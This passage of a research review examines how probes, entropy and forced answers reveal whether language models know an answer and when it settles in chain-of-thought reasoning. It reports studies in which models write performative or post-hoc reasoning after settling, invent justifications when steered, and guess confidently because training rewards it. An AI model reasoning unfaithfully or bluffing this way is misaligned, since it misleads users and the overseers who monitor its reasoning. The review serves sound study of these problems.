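A lower entropy threshold would catch more of these cases, but no practical threshold catches a very improbable token at a position where another token was almost certain. For text the model has already written, the surprisal of each token is a safer filter. By the 1 − q limit, a token can shift the outcome distribution by 20 percentage points only if its probability was at most 80%, or a surprisal of at least 0.32 bits. Keeping every token with at least that surprisal therefore catches every single-token shift of that size, provided that the probabilities match the sampling settings. Entropy is better for finding where the text could have gone differently, including positions where the model chose a likely token. Neither filter will find a change made up of many small shifts.

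Most positions that pass the entropy threshold will be false alarms. The top 20% of a 300-token solution contains 60 positions, but Ko and colleagues found fewer than one cliff token per solution on average, and some of those were noise. Cliff tokens include only sharp drops in the chance of success, but even if sharp rises were several times as common, the great majority of the 60 positions would not be decision points. Raising the threshold is a poor fix because it removes lopsided two-way choices before choices between synonyms.

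Resampling the remaining positions works better, and the filter makes it practical. Pang and colleagues needed 150 continuations for each text, while 64 continuations at every position of a 300-token text would take 19,200. Their limit of five positions is too strict for long reasoning, and a sound test would also need continuations from the original token. Even with both changes, the method would need far fewer continuations than resampling everywhere.

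## Which tokens of a written answer show whether it is right?

In a reply to a factual question, usually only a few tokens state the answer, so we can examine those instead of searching the whole text for uncertain positions. A model's activations at those tokens separate right answers from wrong ones better than its activations elsewhere in the reply. The probabilities of those tokens separate them less well than the activations do, and neither helps much with errors the model makes confidently.

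### Finding the answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, define exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what follows. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford". They use this definition only to check results by hand. For open-ended questions, their software finds the tokens automatically by searching each reply for the reference answer. If it isn't there, a language model extracts the phrase that answers the question, and the software checks that the phrase occurs in the reply. They drop the question after five failed attempts. On 1,000 trivia questions, four models extracted the answers from their own replies with 95% to 99% success.

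Orgad and colleagues then trained probes on the activations at a single token to predict whether the reply was right. They used ten datasets and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which wrote open-ended replies with greedy decoding. The probes worked well just after the prompt, less well as the reply went on, and best at the exact answer tokens. This table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

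| Where the probe reads | Mistral, trivia | Llama 3, trivia | Mistral, mathematics | Llama 3, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The gain from using the answer tokens instead of the reply's last token ranges from 0.02 for Llama 3 on trivia to 0.18 for Mistral on mathematics. Raw token scores also predict errors better when taken only from the answer. In Mistral's trivia replies, the lowest score among the answer tokens predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.63 for the lowest score in the whole reply.

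The software finds right answers by matching the reference, but a language model finds most of the wrong ones, so the two may mark the end of an answer differently. For example, the software would pick "Hartford" out of a right reply, while the language model might pick "New Haven, Connecticut" out of a wrong one. A probe could learn to detect that difference instead of whether the answer is true. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using GPT-4o to extract every answer, right or wrong. Its ordinary probes still reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.89 on four datasets with Llama 3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. So the signal at the answer doesn't depend on this difference, though how much stronger it is than the signal at other tokens might.

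The probes also transferred poorly between tasks. Orgad and colleagues found that a probe tested on a task it was not trained on rarely did better than the raw scores of the answer tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. This is fairly strong evidence against a single internal marker of truth that a probe could detect on every task.

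### What the probe reads

A probe at the end of the question can predict an error before the model has written anything. With greedy decoding, the question determines the entire reply, so the information is there in principle, and later computation makes it easier to read. With sampling, the model can give both right and wrong answers to the same question, and the probe has to give them all the same score. The early peak therefore probably reflects how hard the question is for the model.

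*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this reading in looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions of whether an answer was right once the baseline included question difficulty. They could still separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't do.

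Luo and colleagues asked where the signal at the answer tokens comes from. They blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key tokens, such as "capital" and "South Carolina" in "What is the capital of South Carolina?", and checked whether the probe's prediction about the answer changed. If it flipped, they called the signal question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. They found both kinds in all 12 models they tested, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters.

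As expected, the probe's output moves more in one group than in the other, since the flip defines the groups. A more independent test removed the question and gave the model only its own reply. The question-anchored verdicts changed substantially, while the answer-anchored ones hardly changed. Some replies may restate the question, in which case removing the question would not remove its content.

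Question-anchored answers were right more often and were about better-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that the probe relies on the link between question and answer when the model has learned the fact, and on the answer alone when it hasn't. But whether an answer like "Columbia" is right depends on which state's capital the question asks for, so an answer-anchored probe must be using something that tends to accompany errors, perhaps an unusual name or an awkward phrase. Such a probe could easily stop working on a different set of questions.

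Luo and colleagues used the distinction to train a detector that adjusts how strongly the answer tokens attend to the question, depending on which kind of signal it predicts. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83 on trivia and from 0.70 to 0.79 on questions people typed into Google.

### The first wrong token

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) studied replies by three Llama 2 models and a Mistral model, using a collection that marks each hallucinated passage. The passages had a median length of six to eight tokens. Entropy distinguished the first token of a passage from accurate tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5. This may be because once a model has written the wrong first name, for example, the rest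 of the name follows almost automatically. Averaging entropy over the whole passage will therefore dilute the signal from the first token.

The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy detects falsehood. Most accurate tokens continue a word or phrase and have low entropy, while the first token of a new claim tends to have high entropy whether the claim is true or false. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated tokens with accurate ones at several positions, but not specifically with the first tokens of true claims, so their result may partly show that entropy detects where a claim begins. The AUROC also varied widely between replies.

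Orgad and colleagues found that probes worked better at the last answer token than at the first. When the answer is a name, activations at the last token come after the model has processed the whole name, so a probe there can use all of it. Entropy, however, is low by the end of a name because few alternatives remain.

Another approach is to weight every token by its relevance instead of locating the answer. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, note that "The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" receive different probabilities even though they give the same answer. They trained a small network to judge whether two replies to a question state the same fact. The network also weights each token by how much it bears on the answer, and these weights improved uncertainty estimates made from a single reply.

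### Where entropy peaks in a sentence-long answer

Entropy alone does not reliably locate the answer in a reply, because the answer is not always the most uncertain part. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) marked by hand where each of 500 one-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B stated its answer. They then lined the replies up at that position and averaged the entropy, which peaked sharply at the answer. In individual replies, however, entropy was highest exactly at the answer in only 20% of cases, and within one token of it in 32%.

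Both results can be true because the other peaks fall at different distances from the answer, so averaging smooths them out. In one of the paper's examples, the model settles on an answer about Britain at an early peak and selects the name "Nicola" at a later one. A monitor that checked only the most uncertain token would miss the answer in four out of five replies.

Yeom and colleagues call the position where the model writes its answer the commitment step, although the answer may have been settled earlier. Entropy at that position was a poor guide to correctness. It was higher on average in wrong replies, but the values for right and wrong replies overlapped so much that the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

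### Adding up the spellings

An answer can have several spellings, and they share its probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described this problem in multiple-choice tests, where "PC" can take probability from "computer" and let a wrong option win. Yeom and colleagues apply the idea to the first token of an answer. They collect the accepted names for the right answer, vary the capitals and leading spaces, and add up the probabilities of all the different first tokens:

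P_mass = Σ p(v | text so far), summed over every first token v of an accepted name

In their main example the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names.

| First token | Probability | Answer it could begin |
|---|---|---|
| "Mos" | 0.312 | Moscow (wrong) |
| "Saint" | 0.244 | Saint Basil's Cathedral |
| "C" | 0.131 | another accepted name |
| "St" | 0.115 | St Basil's Cathedral |
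| Other accepted first tokens | 0.011 | other accepted names |

The accepted first tokens have a total probability of 0.501, but greedy decoding picks the single most probable token, which is "Mos". With sampling, the model would begin with an accepted token about half the time and with "Mos" less than a third of the time.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that such competition can't change the winner if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, since adding it to either option would leave the same one ahead. In this example, the gap between "Mos" and "Saint" is 0.068 and the other accepted tokens hold 0.257, so the competition could change the winner.

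Yeom and colleagues then gave 3,000 short questions to nine models that had been further trained to follow users' requests (instruction tuning). They counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the accepted first tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama 3.1 70B.

### Did the model know the answer?

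For most of these cases, the evidence doesn't support the description in the paper's subtitle, that larger models "misfire despite knowing the answer". In about 80% of them, the model began with an accepted first token and then went wrong. But a wrong answer can share that token with the right one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", all the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if the model was going to name the singer from the start. Likewise, an accepted name that begins with "The" would give credit to every answer that begins with "The".

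The following error rates for Qwen3.5-9B come from the paper's breakdown of all the questions on which the accepted first tokens had a probability of at least 0.2.

| Total probability of accepted first tokens | Questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 252 | 75% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 212 | 59% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 203 | 44% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 840 | 31% |

The errors in the first row are expected, because most of the probability was on other tokens. The last row contains 262 of the model's 667 commitment failures. No unaccepted token could have a probability above 0.2 there, so nearly all of these replies must have begun with an accepted token and gone wrong later. The model was wrong almost a third of the time in this row, which suggests that a high total does not show that it knew the answer.

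Some of these replies may be correct. Yeom and colleagues count a reply as right if it contains an accepted name. By that rule, one of their examples of an error, "George Washington Carver" where the right answer is George Washington, would pass. A more likely case is a shortened name. If the list contained only "Queen Elizabeth II", the reply "Queen Elizabeth" would match the first tokens of the accepted name but fail the check. In the two largest tuned models, 77% to 83% of the failures that began with an accepted token also matched an accepted name on the second token.

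In the cleaner cases, the first token matches no accepted name, as with "Mos". These cases make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong answers. For them, Yeom and colleagues claim that the model put as much probability on the right answer as in comparable successes but spread it over more spellings. In Qwen3.5-9B, the probability of the most probable accepted token averaged 0.26 in these failures and 0.78 in the successes.

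But the two groups were not comparable. The total probability of the right answer was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the successes, according to an appendix to the paper. So there was hardly any spreading in either group, and the failures had much less probability on the right answer. Saint Basil's Cathedral is an unusual case, because in every tuned model the wrong token was more probable than all the accepted tokens combined in at least half of the clean failures.

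Yeom and colleagues also tried merging equivalent tokens before choosing the most probable one. This corrected 2.4% of the clean failures in Llama 3.1 70B and 1.8% in Qwen2.5-72B, or about four and two questions out of 3,000. Their merging rule may have missed some equivalents, but even a perfect rule could not correct most of the failures, because the wrong token was more probable than all the right answer's tokens combined.

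The claim that larger models misfire more often also depends on the denominator. Larger models make fewer errors overall, so commitment failures can become a larger share of errors even if the models get better at using what they have learned. A fairer measure is the share of questions the model got wrong among those where the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2. The last column below gives this share, calculated from the paper's counts.

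| Model | Wrong answers out of 3,000 | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Clean cases, share of wrong answers | Wrong when the right answer had at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 41% |
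| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 38% |

By this measure, the largest models fail less often than the smallest. If we count only the clean cases, the failure rate on these questions drops from 12% to 6% between the smallest and largest Qwen models, and from 10% to 8% in the Llama models.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models fail to use facts they have learned. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as stored if the model can usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model also usually answers four questions about it correctly, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

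GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The test is a much sounder measure of knowledge because it grades whole answers, although a fact counts as unknown if the model fails even one of the four questions. These results also suggest that letting a model write more before it answers often fixes failures of recall.

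### What instruction tuning changes

Yeom and colleagues attribute the rise in commitment failures to instruction tuning rather than size. Their strongest evidence comes from the clean failures, where the average probability of the wrong token rose with size in tuned models, from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama. In base models, which haven't had this training, it stayed near 0.3.

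This shows that tuned models favour the winning token more decisively, but not that tuning causes the failures. Among the Llama base models, commitment failures also rose with size, from 18% of wrong answers at 1 billion parameters to 40% at 70 billion. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate was 42% before tuning and 41% after. The small Qwen base models had very low rates, but most of them began their replies with a line break, so the first token had nothing to do with the answer.

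Tuning also concentrates the right answer's probability on one spelling. In the clean failures of Qwen2.5-72B, the most probable accepted token typically had 76% of that probability before tuning and almost all of it afterwards. Competition between spellings is therefore mainly a problem in base models, which few people use directly.

The effect of tuning on activations is less clear. Yeom and colleagues report that probes applied before the first token predict correctness better in tuned models than in base models, by an average of 0.08 AUROC. But in their table for the final layer of four Qwen sizes, the average advantage is less than 0.03, and the base model is slightly ahead at 9 billion parameters.

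### Confident errors

Yeom and colleagues suggest that commitment failures may explain why uncertainty doesn't reveal confident errors. But clean failures can't explain the most confident errors, because the right answer still has a probability of at least 0.2. The wrong first token therefore has a probability of at most 0.8, which gives it a surprisal of at least 0.32 bits. Ten sampled replies would usually include at least one that begins like the right answer. Errors are harder to detect when the wrong answer has nearly all the probability.

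These errors are common. *HACK* (2025) examined errors that models made despite having the necessary knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of those errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why models answer at all in such cases. Training and most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty, so models learn to guess.

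Surprisal at the answer is still informative on average. Across the nine tuned models, the probability of the generated tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.83. But this depends on wrong answers being less probable than right ones. When the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer, low surprisal shows only that other answers were unlikely to be generated. Resampling doesn't help if that answer is wrong, because nearly every continuation repeats it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial question answering, cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion about uncertainty-based methods.

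A probe may be unable to recognise these errors from the activations, for a reason Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. That association can help a model to say where he taught law, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born there, when he was born in Honolulu. Because the model draws on the same association in both cases, its activations may look much the same.

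To test this, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If the change for a wrong answer was larger than the average change for right answers, they classed the error as association-driven. These errors made up 16% of all errors in Llama 3 8B, but 29% of errors about the most popular subjects, which users presumably ask about most. Existing detectors separated association-driven errors from right answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. Some of this gap results from the method, which selects errors that resemble right answers in how they use the subject.

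Orgad and colleagues found a similar pattern without selecting errors in this way. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to recognise patterns in those answers. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for identifying questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions that kept producing the same wrong answer.

Training a model to decline such questions is difficult for the same reason. In two experiments, Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly while keeping its right answers. The model learned to refuse 82% of the time when the wrong answers were ordinary errors, but only 33% of the time when they were association-driven.

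## When does the answer settle in a chain of thought?

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it states its answer. Researchers disagree about when the answer settles, with estimates ranging from before the first word to near the end of the reasoning. They disagree partly because they define settling differently and measure different texts. Much of the remaining difference seems to depend on whether the model could have answered without reasoning.

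### Forcing an answer after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to follow a model's confidence through its reasoning. If pᵢ is the confidence in the answer forced after sentence i, and p₀ is the confidence before any reasoning, the commitment boundary in a text of n sentences is:

i* = the i, from 1 to n, that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

In this invented example the model's final answer is 48, and each number is a single token.

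| Cut after sentence | Forced answer | Probability of the forced answer | Probability of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 48 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 48 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The answer 48 is available after sentence 1 and stable from sentence 4. Confidence in the forced answer, whatever it is, rises most at sentence 3, where the model becomes sure of the wrong number, while confidence in 48 rises most at sentence 4. The study's main text defines pᵢ as confidence in any answer, but an appendix describes it as the probability of the final answer's first token, so it isn't clear which sentence counts as the boundary here. This ambiguity matters only for texts with confident wrong guesses, which are common.

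### The commitment boundary in three models

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 solutions, confidence was usually close to either its starting value or its final one. In the median solution, the largest rise in confidence was 4.6 times the second-largest. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, while gpt-oss-20b often reached it after 43% to 68%.

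The reasoning before the boundary was often a real search. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's solutions with at least one confident temporary guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. In the median pair of attempts at the same problem, 71% of all the temporary guesses appeared in both.

Every text has a largest rise, even if confidence climbs steadily, so a boundary alone doesn't show that confidence changed suddenly. The evidence for a sudden change is the ratio of 4.6, because a steady climb would give a ratio close to 1. However, the study reports this ratio for only one model on one dataset.

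Scalena and colleagues also selected texts in a way that favours a sudden change. They kept a text only if the model answered wrongly without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, so every text they analysed contained a large rise somewhere. This filter also removed questions that the model could answer from the start, so the boundary would probably come earlier on average with all questions included. Their rule against answers that share a first token removed more texts, including 51 of Gemma 4's 90 on AIME 2025.

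To test whether the text after the boundary matters, researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME solutions by up to 5 and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Numbers changed before the boundary, later text deleted | Numbers changed after the boundary, all text kept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
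| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is uneven because the model could read an intact copy of the reasoning that had produced its answer only when the changes came after the boundary. When the changes came before it, the researchers also deleted the later text, which might have repeated or corrected the numbers. A fairer test would change the early numbers and keep the rest. The last column also shows that the later text affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

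Scalena and colleagues then tried to find the boundary from activations alone, by noting when their probe began to predict a final guess. On MATH-500, the probe fired before the boundary in 6% of gpt-oss-20b's texts and at or after it in 92%. The 92% is weak evidence of precision, because a probe that always fired at the end of the text would score 100%. The probe fired exactly at the boundary in 27% of gpt-oss-20b's texts, 15% of Gemma 4's and 4% of Qwen3-14B's. The median delay ranged from 9% of the text for gpt-oss-20b to 30% for Gemma 4. So the probe can often detect that an answer has settled, but it is much less reliable at finding the sentence that settled it.

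### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final choice from the beginning of its reasoning: a probe, forced answers and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read the partial text and named the answer the first model had settled on, if any. The models studied were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B.

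On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly test recall, the probe and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor needed much more text. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three began near chance and generally improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise as the text grows. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

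In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU-Redux texts, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from beginning to end. In one of them, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's reading never changed.

Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, which goes a little beyond the evidence. If the text discusses each option before choosing one, the monitor can't identify the answer until the end, even if the model is checking a first impression that could have turned out wrong. The gap between probe and monitor therefore shows that the answer appears late in the text, but not that the reasoning couldn't have changed it.

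Boppana and colleagues found that the difficulty of the question largely determined how early the answer settled, whereas Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more. The results may differ because Scalena and colleagues filtered out every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning, which removed most of the easy questions that produced the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*.

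The two studies' findings on words such as "wait" are easier to reconcile. Boppana and colleagues found about half as many reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step in texts where the probe was confident throughout (0.020) as in the others (0.045). But they found no consistent link between when a reconsideration occurred and when the probe's reading shifted. Scalena and colleagues found similar rates of these words before and after the boundary. Frequent hesitation is therefore a sign that the question is hard for the model, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the answer is still open at that point.

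In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to determine at each reasoning step whether a model had committed to an answer, using nine models and seven benchmarks. They converted the activations at the end of each step into next-token probabilities, and counted the model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They compared this with whether the text so far contained the correct answer. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches they detected, the probability hardly changed during the step. They interpret these steps as text written after the model had committed.

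That interpretation is too strong. The measure tracks the probability of the correct answer, so a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one counts as uncommitted. As described, the category requires only that this probability be steady, so it could also include steps where the text has already mentioned the correct option but its probability stays low. The committed answer never changed during these steps, but that follows almost automatically from choosing steps with little change. In a better test, replacing the text of such steps lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that their wording mattered little, whether or not the model had settled on an answer.

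### Why the dates differ

Some studies date the answer from when it first becomes available and others from when it becomes stable. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their tokens after reaching their final answer. *Settle* looks for the point after which the forced answer is correct at every check. It found such a point early in 84% to 88% of solutions to MATH-500 problems, at a median of 19% to 32% of the way through the text.

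Dalton applied the same strict criterion to addition problems and found that the models committed only late in the chain of thought. An early correct answer rarely counted as stable because half-finished arithmetic disturbs forced answers. *Settle* and Dalton used similar methods, so their results probably differ because of the tasks.

In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) avoided that disturbance by letting the model continue from each cut instead of forcing an answer. They used puzzles with several correct solutions to separate the model's choice of solution from its ability to solve the puzzle. Commitment built up gradually, reaching 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the reasoning. The choice was uneven from the start. On puzzles with six solutions, each model's favourite made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers. If the model had chosen at random, the most frequent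 solution would be expected to make up 26%.

A gradual average can hide sudden changes in individual texts. If each text jumps from 0 to 1 at a different position, the average over many texts still rises smoothly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also counted changes within individual texts. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key and reach a goal, and repeatedly forced it to choose a direction while it was still reasoning about a move.

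The average probability of the move the model eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, at a median of 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the researchers found an explicit statement of the choice, the preference had almost always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens. The probability rose by nearly as much when they counted only the text before the first mention of a move as a decision, so the model wasn't just repeating a choice it had already written.

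| Source | What counts as settled | Task | Position in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalena and colleagues | Largest rise in confidence | Mathematics, logic and science questions that the model got wrong without reasoning | 13–23% for Gemma 4, 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b |
| Min and colleagues | Final answer reached | Mathematics and science | 48–59% |
| *Settle* | Forced answer correct from then on | Mathematics, solutions that settle early | Median 19–32% |
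| Okcu and colleagues | Forced choice unchanged from then on | Moves on a grid | Median 49% |
| Hou and Tang | 90% commitment when the model continues | Puzzles with several solutions | 40–80% |
| Dalton | Forced answer correct from then on | Addition | Late |

The spacing of the checks also affects where the answer appears to settle. *Concise-9B* (2026), which presents a model trained to think more briefly, checks the answer every 2,048 tokens, so it can place this point up to 2,048 tokens too late. It counts an answer as settled once every later check gives the model's own final answer, right or wrong. For finding when models settle, this definition is better than one based on the correct answer, because models settle on wrong answers too.

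### What a probe reads in the middle of reasoning

A probe that predicts the final answer may only be detecting the next word. When a model compares several candidates in its chain of thought, its activations just before each candidate's name must contain the information needed to write that name. If that name is also the final answer, the probe can appear to have found a decision.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and took activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on these activations, one to predict the candidate the model was about to name and the other to predict its final answer.

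| Model | Next candidate named | Chance level | Final answer | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to state it. In the conclusions of Qwen3.5-4B's texts, the probe identified the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention, 39% of the time four tokens before, and 86% of the time one token before. Two tokens after the mention, accuracy fell back to 39%.

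The activations earlier in the text may have held information about the final answer despite the probes' low accuracy there. Each probe read a single token, and Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes performed near chance even on MMLU-Redux, where a probe that combined many tokens worked well. Han and colleagues partly address this concern by adding an artificial answer signal to the activations, which their probe detected at a tenth of full strength, but a real signal might take a different form.

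Han and colleagues also found the opposite. With Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions and a probe with access to all the text so far, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed, so they could not identify the cause. The task seems likely to be part of it, because a model often has the answer to an MMLU question before it starts writing. On the artificial puzzles, a probe at the end of the prompt did no better than chance, and the model probably had to work out the answer as it wrote.

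### Answers decoded before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes on the last token before the reasoning to predict the model's final yes-or-no answer. They did this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives averages across the five models, calculated from their results.

| Task | AUROC of the probe before reasoning | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
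|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports statement is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The probes did best on the two tasks where reasoning helped little or not at all. Sports statements are a partial exception, because reasoning helped there and the probe still did well. Even with an AUROC of 0.91, the reasoning could still change a fair number of answers.

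An answer can still change even if a probe can read it in advance. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms, the task on which the probes were nearly perfect. Dalton saw the same effect on ten sums that two versions of Olmo 3 both got right without reasoning. Both versions were given complete but mistaken solutions written by the earlier one. The earlier version repeated the mistake all ten times, and the later version did so seven times.

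Results for tool use are similar. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call an external tool. Probes that read the activations before the first reasoning token had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Probe accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end.

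The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end a little over 80% of the time. Up to a fifth of the decisions may have changed during the reasoning, although some of the mismatches must be errors by the early probe. One of the benchmarks also combines requests that fit the available tools with requests from a separate collection that don't. A probe could score well there by distinguishing the two collections, without detecting the model's decision.

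Unlike these early tool choices, the grid moves that Okcu and colleagues studied had not settled at the start of the reasoning, when the eventual move had a probability of only 0.35 among four options. A request often makes it obvious whether a tool is needed, but choosing a direction on a grid with walls and a locked door usually takes some planning.

### Steering before and after the answer settles

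Researchers can test whether an early signal affects the answer with activation steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. both used a vector equal to the average difference between the activations before one choice and those before the other. At the strongest settings, Esakkiraja et al. reversed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions made with reasoning, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction, while a vector from an unrelated task reversed none.

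When steering changed a model's choice, the model often wrote reasons for the new one. A user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, a steered model supported its new answer by calling Lionel Messi a basketball player.

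This is good evidence that the vectors influence the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was fixed before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues added the vector at every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer, and Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept adding it while the model wrote. Steering throughout the text can change the answer at any point. To test for an early decision, they would need to steer only before the reasoning.

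In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared steering at different points in the reasoning. Steering was easier at tokens where the model was more uncertain, so it worked best before the outcome distribution had settled. They take this to suggest that steering requires alternative paths still available to the model.

Some of this pattern would appear even if steering had the same strength everywhere. Suppose steering always adds 2 to the natural log odds of the answer it favours. An answer with a probability of 50% then rises to 88%, while one with a probability of 1% rises to only 7%. The same steering changes the probability much more when the answer is still open, so a fair comparison would measure the change in log odds as well as the change in probability.

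Models also remain steerable after stating an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies sentences such as "Therefore, I think the answer is X", after which a model could plausibly stop. Steering the model's internal confidence at these sentences changes whether it commits to the answer or backtracks. The checking that follows such a sentence therefore depends partly on the model's confidence and is not just a stylistic habit.

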